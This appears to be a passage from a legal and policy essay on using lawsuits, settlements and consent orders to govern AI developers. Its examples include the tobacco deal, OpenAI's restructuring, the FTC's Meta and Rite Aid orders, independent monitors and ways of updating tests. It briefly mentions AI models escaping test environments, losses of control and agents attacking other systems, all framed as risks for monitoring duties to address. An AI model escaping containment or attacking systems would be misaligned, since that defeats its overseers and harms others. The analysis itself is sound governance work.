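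A much larger group of experts reported on the deal only in July, after the parties had announced it in June. At the request of members of Congress, C. Everett Koop, a former surgeon general, and David Kessler, who had recently left as head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), led this advisory committee, whose members came from the main health organisations.

The committee objected mainly to the deal's limits on regulating nicotine. The FDA could not have eliminated nicotine from cigarettes for at least 12 years. To require even a reduction, it would have had to show, among other things, that smokers would not turn to a large black market. The committee wanted the FDA to have full authority without these special restrictions. Kessler was well placed to judge them because he had led the agency's attempt to regulate cigarettes. A federal judge had upheld much of that attempt in April,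 during the settlement talks.

The committee also thought the penalties for missing targets on teenage smoking were too small. Companies would have paid $80 million for each percentage point by which they missed, up to $2 billion a year, so they would have paid the same for missing by 40 points as for missing by 25. Americans then bought roughly 24 billion packs a year, so the maximum penalty came to about 8 cents a pack. It also opposed the limits on lawsuits, which would have ruled out class actions and punitive damages over the companies' past conduct.

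Congress took much of this advice. The cost of the Senate's bill grew from $368.5 billion to about $516 billion, and the companies withdrew their support in April 1998, two months before the bill failed. Koop and Kessler's committee was right about the weaknesses of the deal, but fixing them so late left the FDA worse off. In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had no authority over cigarettes, so for the next nine years it had less power than the 1997 deal would have given it. Smokers did keep their right to seek punitive damages. If the committee had seen a draft in May 1997, the states could have asked for better terms before the companies had decided what they were willing to pay.

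### The "sue and settle" dispute

The states and the tobacco companies were real opponents, but outsiders have a different reason to worry when both sides of a lawsuit want the same result.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, said in 2013 that environmental groups were suing the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for missing deadlines to write rules. In its account, the agency wanted the rules anyway and quickly settled, and the companies that had to obey the rules had no part in the talks. The Chamber counted 60 such settlements from 2009 to 2012 and linked them to more than 100 new rules.

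The Government Accountability Office checked part of this claim in December 2014. It looked at 32 major rules that the EPA had issued over five years and found that nine of them followed seven settlements of suits over missed deadlines. Each settlement set a schedule for issuing rules that a statute already required, and none dictated the content of the rules. The auditors concluded that the suits had a limited effect on the agency's rulemaking.

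This is good evidence that environmental groups were not writing major rules by settlement, but the settlements may still have harmed others. An agency with few staff and a court deadline has to postpone other work, and it has less time to study the rule it is writing.

In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, the EPA administrator under President Trump, issued a directive on such settlements. It told staff to publish notices of lawsuits, contact the states and companies that a settlement might affect, and generally take at least 30 days of public comment on proposed terms. It also told them to try to avoid paying the other side's legal fees, a policy that would have discouraged lawsuits more than it helped outsiders take part in them. Michael Regan, the administrator under President Biden, withdrew the directive in March 2022, arguing that it had discouraged settlements that served the public. Settlements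 under the Clean Air Act kept a 30-day comment period because the Act itself requires one.

The auditors' distinction between a rule's schedule and its content is useful for AI. Everybody can still comment on the proposal if a settlement only commits a state agency to propose rules on model testing by June, but they have little left to comment on if it sets the passing score. A developer might welcome a settlement that sets the score if its own models already passed and a competitor's did not.

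### What outsiders asked of OpenAI and what they got

California has a better procedure for consulting the public about hospitals than about AI developers. State law requires the attorney general to hold at least one public meeting before deciding whether a nonprofit hospital may be sold. No such law applied to OpenAI's restructuring, so people who wanted to influence it had to write letters, campaign, or accept an invitation from the company.

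More than 50 California foundations, unions and community groups petitioned Bonta on April 9, 2025, to investigate OpenAI, sue to halt its restructuring, and move the nonprofit's assets to charities with no ties to the company. They modeled their request on the 1990s conversions of nonprofit health insurers into for-profit companies, when regulators made the insurers give billions of dollars to new, independent charities. Several signers were foundations and could in theory have received some of OpenAI's money. One of them, The California Endowment, was created through a health insurer's conversion.

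OpenAI replied that it was already consulting people. The Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI's for-profit transition* (2025) quotes the company as looking forward to advice from community leaders on its new advisory commission. In a letter to Bonta in May, OpenAI (2025) wrote that many of the petition's legal arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts" and said it had discussed those facts in detail with his office. The petitioners could also write letters, but they had no right to hear what OpenAI told the office or to correct it.

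The company had convened the commission only in April, the same month as the petition. The journalist Sharon Goldman (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI taps high-profile advisors for its nonprofit* that it did so just when it needed support for its plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business. The members included the labour organiser Dolores Huerta, and the convener was Daniel Zingale, a former adviser to three California governors.

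The Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit (2025) consulted more than 500 people and 100 organisations in three months. It reported that it arranged every meeting on its own terms and that OpenAI gave it full access to senior researchers. But OpenAI had asked it mainly how the nonprofit should spend money, which was not what the attorneys general had to decide. The consultation was also almost entirely American, although the nonprofit's mission concerns all of humanity. Participants complained that consultation in general "too often arrives after decisions are made".

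The commission's requests went beyond philanthropy. It wanted lasting oversight by the attorneys general and protection from interference by the business. It also wanted the nonprofit to pay for independent safety research and for outside groups, including labour and human rights organisations, to try to break AI systems before others did. The table below compares the main requests with the outcome.

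| Request | Who made it | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Move the assets to charities fully independent of OpenAI | Petitioners | No; the OpenAI Foundation keeps them |
| Value the assets at $97.4 billion or more, the sum that Elon Musk and other investors had bid | Petitioners | Yes; the Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion |
| Account fully for everything the nonprofit received, spent and developed | Petitioners | Not in public; OpenAI gave its information to the attorneys general |
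| Keep the attorneys general involved | Commission | Yes; regular meetings and notice of major changes |
| Publish regular reports with evidence of success | Commission | Partly; a yearly report on progress, with no set contents |
| Guarantee the nonprofit enough money in perpetuity | Commission | Partly; a large shareholding and free services from the company |
| Pay for independent safety research and outside testing | Commission | Not in the agreement |
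| Show the public how its feedback changes decisions | Commission | Not in the agreement |

The Foundation's $130 billion stake is less of a success than it appears. Musk's bid was about 32 percent of OpenAI's value, which press reports put at $300 billion in February 2025. According to LAist, the Foundation received about 26 percent of the restructured company, which by then was worth some $500 billion. But the Foundation also kept the power to appoint the company's directors, which a buyer would have wanted for itself.

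The petitioners lost on independence, which mattered most to them. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on the company's board as well, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published a year after the deal. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* reports that when the deal closed, Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because nobody had seen it impose its values on the business. The safety committee's two formal requests to delay models are some evidence against his claim. Public Citizen has since stopped relying on attorneys general and is now a plaintiff itself in the suit to freeze new models.

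Outside pressure may still have improved the result. OpenAI gave up its plan to separate the nonprofit from the business less than a month after the petition, and Not For Private Gain, which ran a parallel campaign, credits the petitioners and former OpenAI employees with helping. But both attorneys general had started asking questions months earlier, so nobody can say how much of the change the letters caused. The commission's influence is even harder to trace. OpenAI's board thanked it and promised to keep listening, but did not accept or reject any specific recommendation. Newsday noted that the recommendations were not binding, though others might use them to judge OpenAI later.

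The public never had a chance to comment on the final terms. OpenAI gave formal notice of the transaction on October 10 and 13, according to the memorandum published by the California Attorney General's office, and the parties signed on October 27. As a result, some terms affect people who had no say in them. For example, OpenAI agreed to publish its charter, which includes a promise to stop competing with, and start helping, another safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Such a project would probably belong to a rival developer, which did not sign the memorandum and normally could not enforce it. According to Not For Private Gain, the promise does not legally bind OpenAI's company unless it appears in the certificate of incorporation, and it does not appear there.

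Scientists have no guaranteed role either. The Foundation pays for the attorney general's experts only when they review a major transaction, so the state would have to pay for a specialist to examine a dangerous model.

### The order to keep ChatGPT logs

ChatGPT users had even less influence when a court order affected them directly. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they wanted evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete. These included conversations that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days.

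Two users tried to intervene. Wang refused the first because he had filed on behalf of his company, and a company needs a lawyer to appear in federal court. The second, Aidan Hunt, filed for himself. He said he had sometimes given ChatGPT highly sensitive information, and he called the order a "nationwide mass surveillance program". Wang refused his request in June, saying that a private company keeping data for a lawsuit is not surveillance and that his constitutional questions were a side issue in a copyright case.

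She was right about surveillance, since the data stayed with OpenAI and the government was not reading it. But a conversation that still exists can leak or become evidence in another dispute, which a user who deleted it had tried to prevent. OpenAI did raise its users' privacy when it fought the order. However, it also wanted to avoid storage costs and the risk that the logs would help the publishers, and a party with mixed motives may drop a good argument when it no longer needs it.

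OpenAI and the publishers later agreed to end the general duty, and OpenAI could resume normal deletion from September 26, after about four and a half months. The logs it had already saved remained available for the case. The court then ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

Wang could have appointed one independent lawyer to represent all the worried users. Letting each of them intervene would not have worked. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, so if one in 100,000 had joined the case, that would have added 5,000 parties. Bankruptcy courts already make similar appointments, which is why Character.AI's users have a privacy ombudsman.

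### Judging whether participation was adequate

The parties have good reasons to negotiate in private. OpenAI will be more willing to tell Bonta which of its safeguards are failing if competitors, hackers and the lawyers in dozens of other suits are not listening. The rules of evidence limit how those lawyers can use a settlement offer in court but do not stop anyone from reading a published one. Private talks are also faster, and fewer participants can hold out for something unrelated. The alternative is often a trial, where outsiders may watch but have no more control over the result.

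All of this supports private bargaining much better than it supports keeping the draft secret until it is binding. In the Meta case, a 60-day comment period would have added only about 6 percent to the 34 months the states needed. A company can start complying on the day it signs while comments come in, and the parties can redact details that would help an attacker. Most of the following questions can be skipped for a three-week emergency order, but each should have a good answer if the terms will last ten years.

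1. Who will have to live with the terms, including people who were never part of the dispute? In the Meta case, a complete list would have included every adult user.
2. Did those people see the actual wording before it became binding, and have at least 30 days to respond? For OpenAI's restructuring agreement the answer is no.
3. Who chose their representatives, and who paid them? OpenAI picked its own advisory commission, and the attorneys general picked Myers. Either choice can produce honest advice, but people outside the talks have less reason to trust it.
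4. Did independent specialists check the technical terms while the parties could still change them? Koop and Kessler's committee reported a month too late.
5. Did the parties answer the main objections in writing, with reasons? The Justice Department has to do this in antitrust settlements. OpenAI's board did not do it for its commission.
6. Could an objection have changed anything? A judge who can refuse the settlement, or a clause that lets the parties amend it after comments, makes this possible.
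7. Can the people affected find out later whether the company is keeping its promises, and complain to someone who has to reply? Anthropic's agreement with the music publishers gives them this right, but OpenAI's with California gives it to nobody outside the attorney general's office.

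## Monitoring, enforcing and changing the terms

A right to complain is useful only if somebody can check the complaint and make the company act on it. Most long-running orders and settlements go through similar steps, so the parties can plan for checking and enforcement before they sign.

| Step | The choice to make | A sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | What the company must report, and how soon | The reports describe policies and never mention a failure |
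| Audits | What the auditor must test for itself | Most of the evidence comes from the company's managers |
| Monitor | Who picks the monitor, who pays, and what it can inspect | The monitor learns about incidents from the news |
| Notice of breach | Who can give notice, and how long the company has to fix the fault | The same fault returns after every fix |
| Penalty | What counts as one violation | The company pays and carries on |
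| Amendment | Who can change the terms, and for what reasons | The argument about the power to amend outlasts the problem |
| Expiry | A fixed date, or a result the company must reach first | The duty ends while the danger remains |

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, has been through nearly all of these steps with the FTC.

### Facebook's first order

The FTC accused Facebook of telling users they could keep their information private and then repeatedly letting others see it. Facebook denied wrongdoing but accepted an order in 2012. According to the FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority*, the order barred the company from misrepresenting how it protected personal information and required a privacy program "reasonably designed" to address the risks. An outside firm had to assess the program every two years.

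Facebook let apps collect data about their users' friends and disclosed this on its main privacy page. The FTC alleged that Facebook began breaching the order four months after it became final, when it removed the disclosure but kept sharing the data. In April 2014 Facebook announced that it would end the practice, but it allegedly continued for some apps until at least June 2018. Facebook also allegedly punished rule-breaking developers less severely if they brought in a lot of money.

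The outside assessments did not stop any of this. Facebook hired and paid the accounting firm PwC, which reported in 2017 that the company's privacy controls were working effectively. The report covered the two years to February 2017, during which Facebook learned that a researcher had passed its users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. The FTC opened its investigation only in March 2018, after newspapers exposed the affair.

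In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about a month of revenue at its 2018 rate and almost 20 times the largest earlier penalty for a privacy or data security violation anywhere. The maximum penalty at the time was $42,530 per violation, so the payment corresponds to about 118,000 violations. Facebook had more than 185 million daily users in the United States and Canada, and one violation for each of them would have brought the maximum to nearly $8 trillion. The parties therefore negotiated the amount rather than calculating it from the number of violations. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement because they thought it neither fixed the causes of the violations nor deterred new ones.

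### The second order and the dispute over changing it

The 2019 settlement also replaced the old terms with a stricter 20-year order, which took effect in 2020. Facebook had to create an independent privacy committee on its board and review every new or changed product for privacy risks before launch. If an incident compromised the data of 500 or more users, Facebook had to send the FTC documentation within 30 days of discovering it. Mark Zuckerberg had to certify every quarter that the privacy program complied, and he faced personal civil and criminal penalties if he certified falsely. The outside assessor, which the FTC could approve or remove, had to do its own testing.

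The assessor's report on the six months to April 2021 identified several gaps and weaknesses in the program, which the FTC believed posed substantial risks to the public. The contrast with PwC's favourable report suggests that the new rules made the assessor more independent. But the second order also required more of Facebook, so an assessor could find more failings. The public cannot judge how serious the problems were, because the FTC blacked out the number of gaps in its published decision.

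In May 2023 the FTC proposed to tighten the order again. Besides the assessor's findings, it alleged that some apps had kept receiving users' data until mid-2020, although Facebook had promised in 2018 to cut off any app that a user had not opened for 90 days. It also alleged that children using the Messenger Kids app could talk to people their parents had not approved. The new terms would stop Meta from making money from minors' data and from releasing any new product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy program had no material gaps. Meta's lawyer told the commission in November 2024 that the company "does vigorously dispute" the allegations, according to a transcript from the FTC (2024). He argued that the agency could not change the order in this way even if the allegations were true.

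The FTC chose to reopen the order itself rather than go to court to prove that Meta had broken it, as it had prepared to do in 2019. It acted under a statute that lets it modify its orders when facts or law have changed or the public interest requires it. The law firm Kelley Drye objected in *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data* that this let the agency extend the order to new conduct without arguing its compliance case before a judge.

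The FTC's attempt to change the settlement's privacy terms has been slow. In November 2023 Judge Timothy Kelly, who had approved the 2019 settlement, held that he had no power over the dispute because the privacy terms were in an attachment to his order and he had never ordered Meta to obey them. A second judge refused to halt the FTC's proceedings in March 2024, and the commission ruled in January 2025 that it had authority to continue. An appeals court then let Meta take its challenge back to the district court (Bloomberg Law, *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision*, 2025). In April 2026 the government was still opposing a renewed motion by Meta to stop the reopening (MLex, *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening*, 2026). By then the parties had argued for almost three years over whether the FTC could change the order, and nobody had decided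 whether the alleged breaches took place.

Much of that delay arose because it was unclear who controlled the terms. A state settling with an AI developer can avoid this problem by writing every duty into the body of the court's order and naming who may amend the order.

The orders changed how Meta works. The company now has a privacy committee, reviews before launch and executives who must certify its compliance, and Meta said in 2025 that it had spent more than $8 billion on privacy since 2019. The second order also banned some practices, such as targeting ads with phone numbers that people had given for account security. But neither order stopped Facebook from collecting personal data to sell advertising, which brought in most of its revenue and gave it the incentive to share and use the data so freely.

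### Who chooses and pays the monitor

Facebook's assessor is one kind of monitor, an independent person or firm that checks whether a company complies with an order or settlement. The company nearly always pays the monitor and often proposes the candidates, so a monitor that hopes for more work from that company has a reason to be lenient.

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each plant normally chose and paid its own auditor. Those auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and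 had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment method alone.

A court could copy this arrangement by making a developer pay into a fund that the state or the judge uses to hire the monitor. The repeat measurements would be harder to copy, because only a few organisations can test whether a frontier model can break out of its environment, and many of them depend on developers for access or income.

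The Justice Department's 2002 antitrust settlement with Microsoft shows what a skilled technical monitor can do. It set up a committee of three software experts with access to Microsoft's source code and staff. The government chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. Microsoft paid for all three. The committee spent much of its time checking the technical documents that Microsoft had to provide so that competitors' software could work with Windows. It kept finding errors and omissions, and the judge extended the settlement, originally due to end in November 2007, until May 2011. A lawyer reading Microsoft's compliance reports would probably have missed many of these faults. But the settlement barred the committee's findings from any enforcement hearing, so the government would have had to prove a breach with other evidence.

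### Rite Aid and the duty to test

The FTC wrote an unusually detailed set of testing duties for an AI system in its case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. In December 2023 the FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that employees followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. The FTC also alleged that false matches were more likely in stores in areas where Black or Asian residents were the largest group. Rite Aid neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

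The FTC (2023) alleged that Rite Aid had broken a 2010 order on data security, partly by failing to keep records of its compliance. For example, according to the agency, the company had assessed many of its suppliers' security only orally. A duty to keep records makes enforcement easier because a missing document is itself a breach, so the agency does not have to prove that the supplier's security was poor.

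The FTC's *Decision and Order* banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its stores for five years. If the company used any other automated system that analysed customers' bodies or voices for security, it had to do the following:

- Test the system before use and at least every 12 months, in conditions close to those in the stores.
- Measure how often it was wrong, and whether its error rate varied with race, sex, age or disability.
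- Record whether each result was wrong and what employees did about it.
- Review its database every month and remove any sample linked to two or more errors.
- Stop using the system if it lacked sound scientific evidence of accuracy, or if it could not promptly remove a serious risk to customers.

The company had to reply to a customer's complaint within seven days and give the customer the result of an investigation within another thirty. The order also required a separate assessor, approved by the FTC, to examine the company's data security every two years. The assessor could not rely mainly on managers' statements. It also had to report how many hours each member of its team worked, which makes a superficial assessment easier to spot.

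The order does not set a maximum error rate. Leaving it out would have helped the order last, because the same duties could apply to a system invented ten years later, but the parties could disagree about whether a system was accurate enough. The order refers them to standards "generally accepted in the relevant scientific fields". This should work fairly well for face recognition, since an employee can compare a match with an identity document. Scientists have no comparable standard for deciding whether an AI agent is likely to escape from a test.

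The order was to last 20 years and would have run for another 20 if the FTC sued over a breach. But Rite Aid was bankrupt when it settled, and it closed its last stores in October 2025, so there is no good evidence on whether the testing duties would have worked.

### What a breach costs

A judge can hold a company in civil contempt to make it comply or to compensate the people it harmed. To force compliance, a judge typically imposes a daily fine, such as $100,000, until the company obeys. Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience and requires stronger proof.

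Contempt can work quickly when the duty is clear. A 2015 court order limited the types of businesses for which Cardflex could process payments. The FTC asked for a finding of contempt in December 2025, and a judge granted the request five months later and ordered $6.5 million in compensation, according to the FTC's *Semiannual Federal Court Litigation Status Report* (2026). But the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019) that civil contempt is inappropriate if there is a "fair ground of doubt" about whether the order barred the conduct. This standard protects a developer under a vague order, even if its conduct was dangerous.

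A company can also obey the words of an order while defeating its purpose. In 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who later approved Meta's settlement with the states, ordered Apple to let app makers direct customers to payment methods outside its App Store. The order rested on California's Unfair Competition Law, which the state is now using against OpenAI. Apple complied but charged a commission of up to 27 percent on the outside purchases, which left app makers little reason to direct customers there. The judge held Apple in contempt in April 2025 and barred it from charging any commission on them. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding that December but considered a complete ban on commissions too harsh.

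If the California court issues an injunction against OpenAI, an intentional violation would carry a civil penalty of up to $6,000, compared with $2,500 for an ordinary violation of the same law. Each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation, so a year-long breach would cost at most $2.19 million if the court counted one violation a day. If the court counted each of 700 unmonitored agents separately for 60 days, the maximum would be $252 million. A California judge can also punish contempt, but the ordinary fine is at most $1,000 per act, and jail is a realistic threat only to individuals. To avoid relying on these figures, the state could negotiate a fixed payment for each type of breach, as environmental settlements often do.

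Many settlements give a company a grace period to fix a breach before the other side can seek a penalty. Thirty days is sensible for a late report, but it would be far too long for a model that is attacking other companies' computers. A settlement with an AI developer should therefore exclude some breaches from the grace period. It could also withdraw the grace period once the developer has used it twice for the same fault.

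### How courts change an old order

A company bound by a court order may later ask the judge to change it. The leading federal case is *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County* (1992). Officials in Boston had agreed in a 1979 consent decree to build a jail with single cells. The number of inmates then grew much faster than expected, and the sheriff asked to put two men in some cells. The U.S. Supreme Court said that a party seeking a change must show that facts or law have changed significantly and that the proposed change suits the new circumstances. The party may succeed if compliance has become much more burdensome, if unforeseen obstacles make the decree unworkable, or if enforcement would harm the public. It normally cannot rely on events it actually anticipated when it agreed to the decree.

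That last rule matters for AI because developers and states both expect models to improve, so neither could easily claim that an improvement was unexpected. An unexpected type of attack or a new federal law would be a better reason to change the terms. California's rule is somewhat more flexible, because a state judge may also modify an injunction when that would serve "the ends of justice".

*Horne v. Flores* (2009) made it easier for governments to get out of old court orders. Arizona had been under orders for years to improve its teaching of students still learning English. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court told the lower courts to ask whether the state was now obeying the federal law by other means, even if it had not spent the money as ordered. The majority also worried that officials sometimes agree to decrees that bind their successors. Most of this reasoning concerns elected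 governments, so a company could use only part of it. OpenAI might argue, for example, that a new containment method had solved the original problem and made the court-ordered one pointless.

### When a new government can undo a settlement

The FTC's order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant, lasted just over a year. The commission had alleged that subscribers could use the tool to produce large numbers of false customer reviews, and Rytr agreed not to offer any service for generating reviews or testimonials. The order became final on December 16, 2024, and the commission set it aside on December 22, 2025.

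In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC reasoned that the complaint did not describe a violation of law. The complaint did not allege that anyone had published a false review written with Rytr, or that the company knew of customers using its reviews to deceive people. The tool also had legitimate uses, such as drafting an honest review. The commission concluded that the order did not benefit consumers and "unduly burdens AI innovation". President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had told the agency to look for such orders, and Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes the Rytr decision as the first result.

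The facts about Rytr had not changed when the FTC vacated its consent order in December 2025, but Andrew Ferguson, who had dissented from the original order, was now chairman. He and Mark Meador, both Republicans, were the only members of the five-seat commission, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025). Their legal objections are serious, since most writing tools can produce lies, and they said the FTC would keep acting against companies that deceive people about what their AI can do. Even so, the decision exposes a general weakness in settlements. A company can agree to more than the law requires, but a later commission may treat those extra terms as a reason to cancel the order.

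The FTC used the same statutory power to seek stricter terms for Meta and to release Rytr from its order. Meta resisted the new terms and has delayed them for years. Rytr consented to its release and waived the usual notice, so nobody in the case opposed it. Consumers who preferred the old order had not been parties and would have struggled to challenge the decision in court.

A consent judgment is harder to undo because a judge has to agree. In April 2017 the Trump administration asked for more time to review a police reform agreement with Baltimore that the previous administration had negotiated, but the judge signed it within days. In 2025 the second Trump administration asked to drop a similar agreement with Minneapolis that the judge had not yet approved, and he dismissed the case. Minneapolis remained bound by a separate agreement with the state of Minnesota, enforceable in state court.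 A second enforcer with different political leadership is therefore a useful protection. But no arrangement can force a government to look for breaches, and an order still in force may achieve little if the agency stops reading the reports.

### Keeping the terms current as models change

In the earlier example, a term covers any model that can solve at least half the tasks in a named hacking test. When the parties sign, the best model solves 30 percent. A year later, every new model solves at least 95 percent, so the test can no longer distinguish a capable model from a far more dangerous one. A term that names a particular model could become irrelevant even sooner, on the day a new model replaces the one it names.

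A requirement to follow "current best practice" would never go out of date, but it is as vague as the FTC's failed order against LabMD, so a developer who breached it would probably escape contempt. The parties could instead refer to the latest edition of a published testing standard and give the developer 90 days to adopt each new edition. That is definite enough to enforce, but it would let the body that writes the standard change the developer's duties without being a party to the settlement, and that body might listen mostly to developers.

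Three other methods are available, and each suits a different part of a settlement.

| Method | How it keeps terms current | Main weakness | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | The parties propose changes to the judge at set intervals | Whoever benefits from the old terms can stall | Deciding which models the order covers |
| Technical monitor with power to update tests | The monitor replaces an outdated test within weeks | The developer may object that the monitor is writing its duties | The content and difficulty of tests |
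| Expiry date | A term lapses unless someone renews it | The state may have lost its bargaining power by then | Specific technical methods |

Scheduled reviews are the easiest to agree on and probably the slowest. With an annual review, three months of negotiation and six months of litigation, a test that stopped working the day after one review could stay in force for 21 months. The parties can reduce the incentive to stall by deciding in advance which test applies during a dispute. The developer would want a slow decision if the old test applied until the judge ruled, but a quick one if the monitor's proposal applied instead.

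Giving a monitor the power to update tests comes closest to keeping pace with changes in models. That power needs limits like those suggested for the outside expert in the California case, who could replace old tasks only with new ones of similar difficulty. A consent judgment could go a little further by stating the test's purpose, such as detecting whether a model can break into a protected network, and letting the monitor change the pass mark too. The auditor in Meta's 2026 settlement has less power than such a monitor would.

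Expiry dates work best when they vary by duty. A rule that requires a particular type of isolated computer might lapse after 18 months unless the monitor renews it, while the duties to keep logs, report escapes and give the monitor access could last ten years. These longer duties do not depend on how a model works, and they would give the state the evidence it needs to replace an expired technical rule. If every duty ended on the same day, the state would have to subpoena that evidence.

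## Extending one company's obligations to a whole industry

A settlement binds only the company that signed it, even if its terms keep up with new models. Competitors would take on the same duties only through precedent, imitation, insurers' conditions or a statute.

### How one outcome reaches other companies

In March 1928 two tugs lost the coal barges they were towing in a gale off New Jersey. Neither had a working radio to receive the forecast that led other tugs to take shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, so the owner could say it had followed industry practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful device. Other owners in the region then had to expect the same result. A similar precedent could make a sealed test environment part of reasonable care for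 every AI developer in a state. No appeals court has yet issued such a ruling in the chatbot suits, and *Garcia* was only a trial judge's decision.

Companies also copy a measure when they fear being sued next. Solove and Hartzog reported in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014) that companies' privacy lawyers studied the FTC's settlements and treated them much like court precedents. AI companies now get similar advice. In Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026), the lawyer Lena Kempe drew lessons from *Garcia* for firms not involved in the case. She told them to consider testing chatbots for emotionally manipulative answers, to record the results, and to require business customers to report uses outside their contracts.

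Such advice is not evidence that companies followed it. Meta may have been imitating Character.AI when it decided in January 2026 to block teenagers from its AI characters, two months after Character.AI's own limits took effect. But Meta was about to face a New Mexico jury over child safety, so it had its own reasons to block them.

Insurers can spread a safety measure by refusing to cover companies that lack it. *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (Rappaport 2017) describes how insurers that pay for lawsuits over police misconduct press towns to change their policies and training. A town that loses its coverage may have to give up its police force, as Maywood, California, did in 2010. Insurers could make similar demands of AI developers, but van der Merwe and colleagues (2024) noted that the public record did not show how much liability insurance frontier developers had, and that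 some scholars think insurers' influence is overstated. Insurers can also exclude AI risks from their policies, which leaves them no reason to inspect those risks. Since January 2026, the standard policy forms that many American insurers use have offered optional exclusions for generative AI.

Legislatures sometimes copy a settlement's terms into law. In February 2012 the five largest American mortgage servicers, which collect payments and handle foreclosures, settled with the federal government and 49 states. They agreed to restrict "dual tracking", pursuing a foreclosure while still considering the homeowner's request for easier terms. Five months later California passed a law that applied similar restrictions to other servicers and let homeowners sue over serious violations. The state law remained in force after the settlement's rules expired, which they did after three and a half years.

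The nearest AI counterpart is SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots. The state enacted it in October 2025, after Garcia and other parents sued but before they settled, so the lawsuits may have influenced it but the settlement terms could not have. The mortgage example is the most promising model for AI safety, because a state could test a monitoring duty on one developer and then write the version that worked into a statute. Imitation and insurance are quicker, but a determined company can still refuse.

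### The debate over regulation through litigation

Critics object that lawsuits and settlements let lawyers make policy for an industry without a legislative vote. The economist W. Kip Viscusi argued in *Regulation through Litigation* (2002) that the public has less say than in ordinary regulation and that the people who choose the rules are less accountable. The tobacco settlement payments, for example, worked much like a tax, but no legislature had voted for them as one.

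*Regulation by Litigation* (Morriss, Yandle and Dorchak, 2009) argues that officials sue partly to avoid the procedures that limit them when they write rules. In one of its cases, the EPA accused seven makers of heavy diesel engines in 1998 of using software that kept emissions low in official tests but let them rise on the highway. Most of the companies agreed to meet the 2004 emission standard by October 2002. The Clean Air Act normally guarantees engine makers four years' notice of a new standard, but the settlements bypassed this requirement. Trucking companies bought extra trucks with the older engines before the deadline, which delayed some of the emission reductions.

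This criticism assumes that an elected body would otherwise make the decision, which is only partly true for AI. Congress has passed no comprehensive law, but state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to a trade group's count in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to plan for catastrophic risks and be able to shut a model down. A San Francisco judge who ordered those same measures after a lawsuit would be imposing requirements that the state's political process had rejected. An order to repair a particular test environment would be much less of a problem.

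The complaint about unelected lawyers applies less to most state attorneys general, because voters in 43 states elect theirs and can remove one who sues too much or too little. Voters have no such control over Public Citizen, whose suit asking a court to freeze the development of more capable models is the clearest example of what Viscusi and the other critics fear.

They also assume that courts are worse than regulators at weighing costs and benefits. There is a good case for this in AI. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that developers create benefits for people who never pay them, so heavy liability could discourage useful work. Judges and juries may lack technical knowledge, and many experts who could help them have close ties to the developers. But regulators face the same shortage of independent experts, and companies may find one agency easier to influence than dozens of courts.

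Timothy Lytton, a law professor, defends lawsuits mainly for their effects outside the courtroom. His *Holding Bishops Accountable* (2008) examines suits by people whom Catholic priests had abused as children. The suits made church files public and shifted attention from individual priests to the bishops who had protected them. American bishops adopted a national policy on abuse in 2002, and several states extended the duty to report child abuse to clergy. On this view, a lawsuit can give regulators the information and the motive to write the right rule, even if it doesn't produce that rule itself.

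Lytton's argument depends on the information becoming public, which has sometimes happened in AI. Musk's suit produced sworn testimony about OpenAI's safety committee, and California's complaint made public the figure of more than 80 losses of control. But the Character.AI families settled before a trial could reveal much.

Lytton's argument also depends on officials responding to lawsuits by extending safety obligations rather than shielding the industry. After dozens of American cities and counties sued gun makers, Congress passed a law in 2005 that protected the industry from most such suits. The early signs for AI are more favourable to Lytton's argument. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was adding wider incident reporting to her AI bill. However, OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack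 in July, so her change may have had little to do with California's suit.

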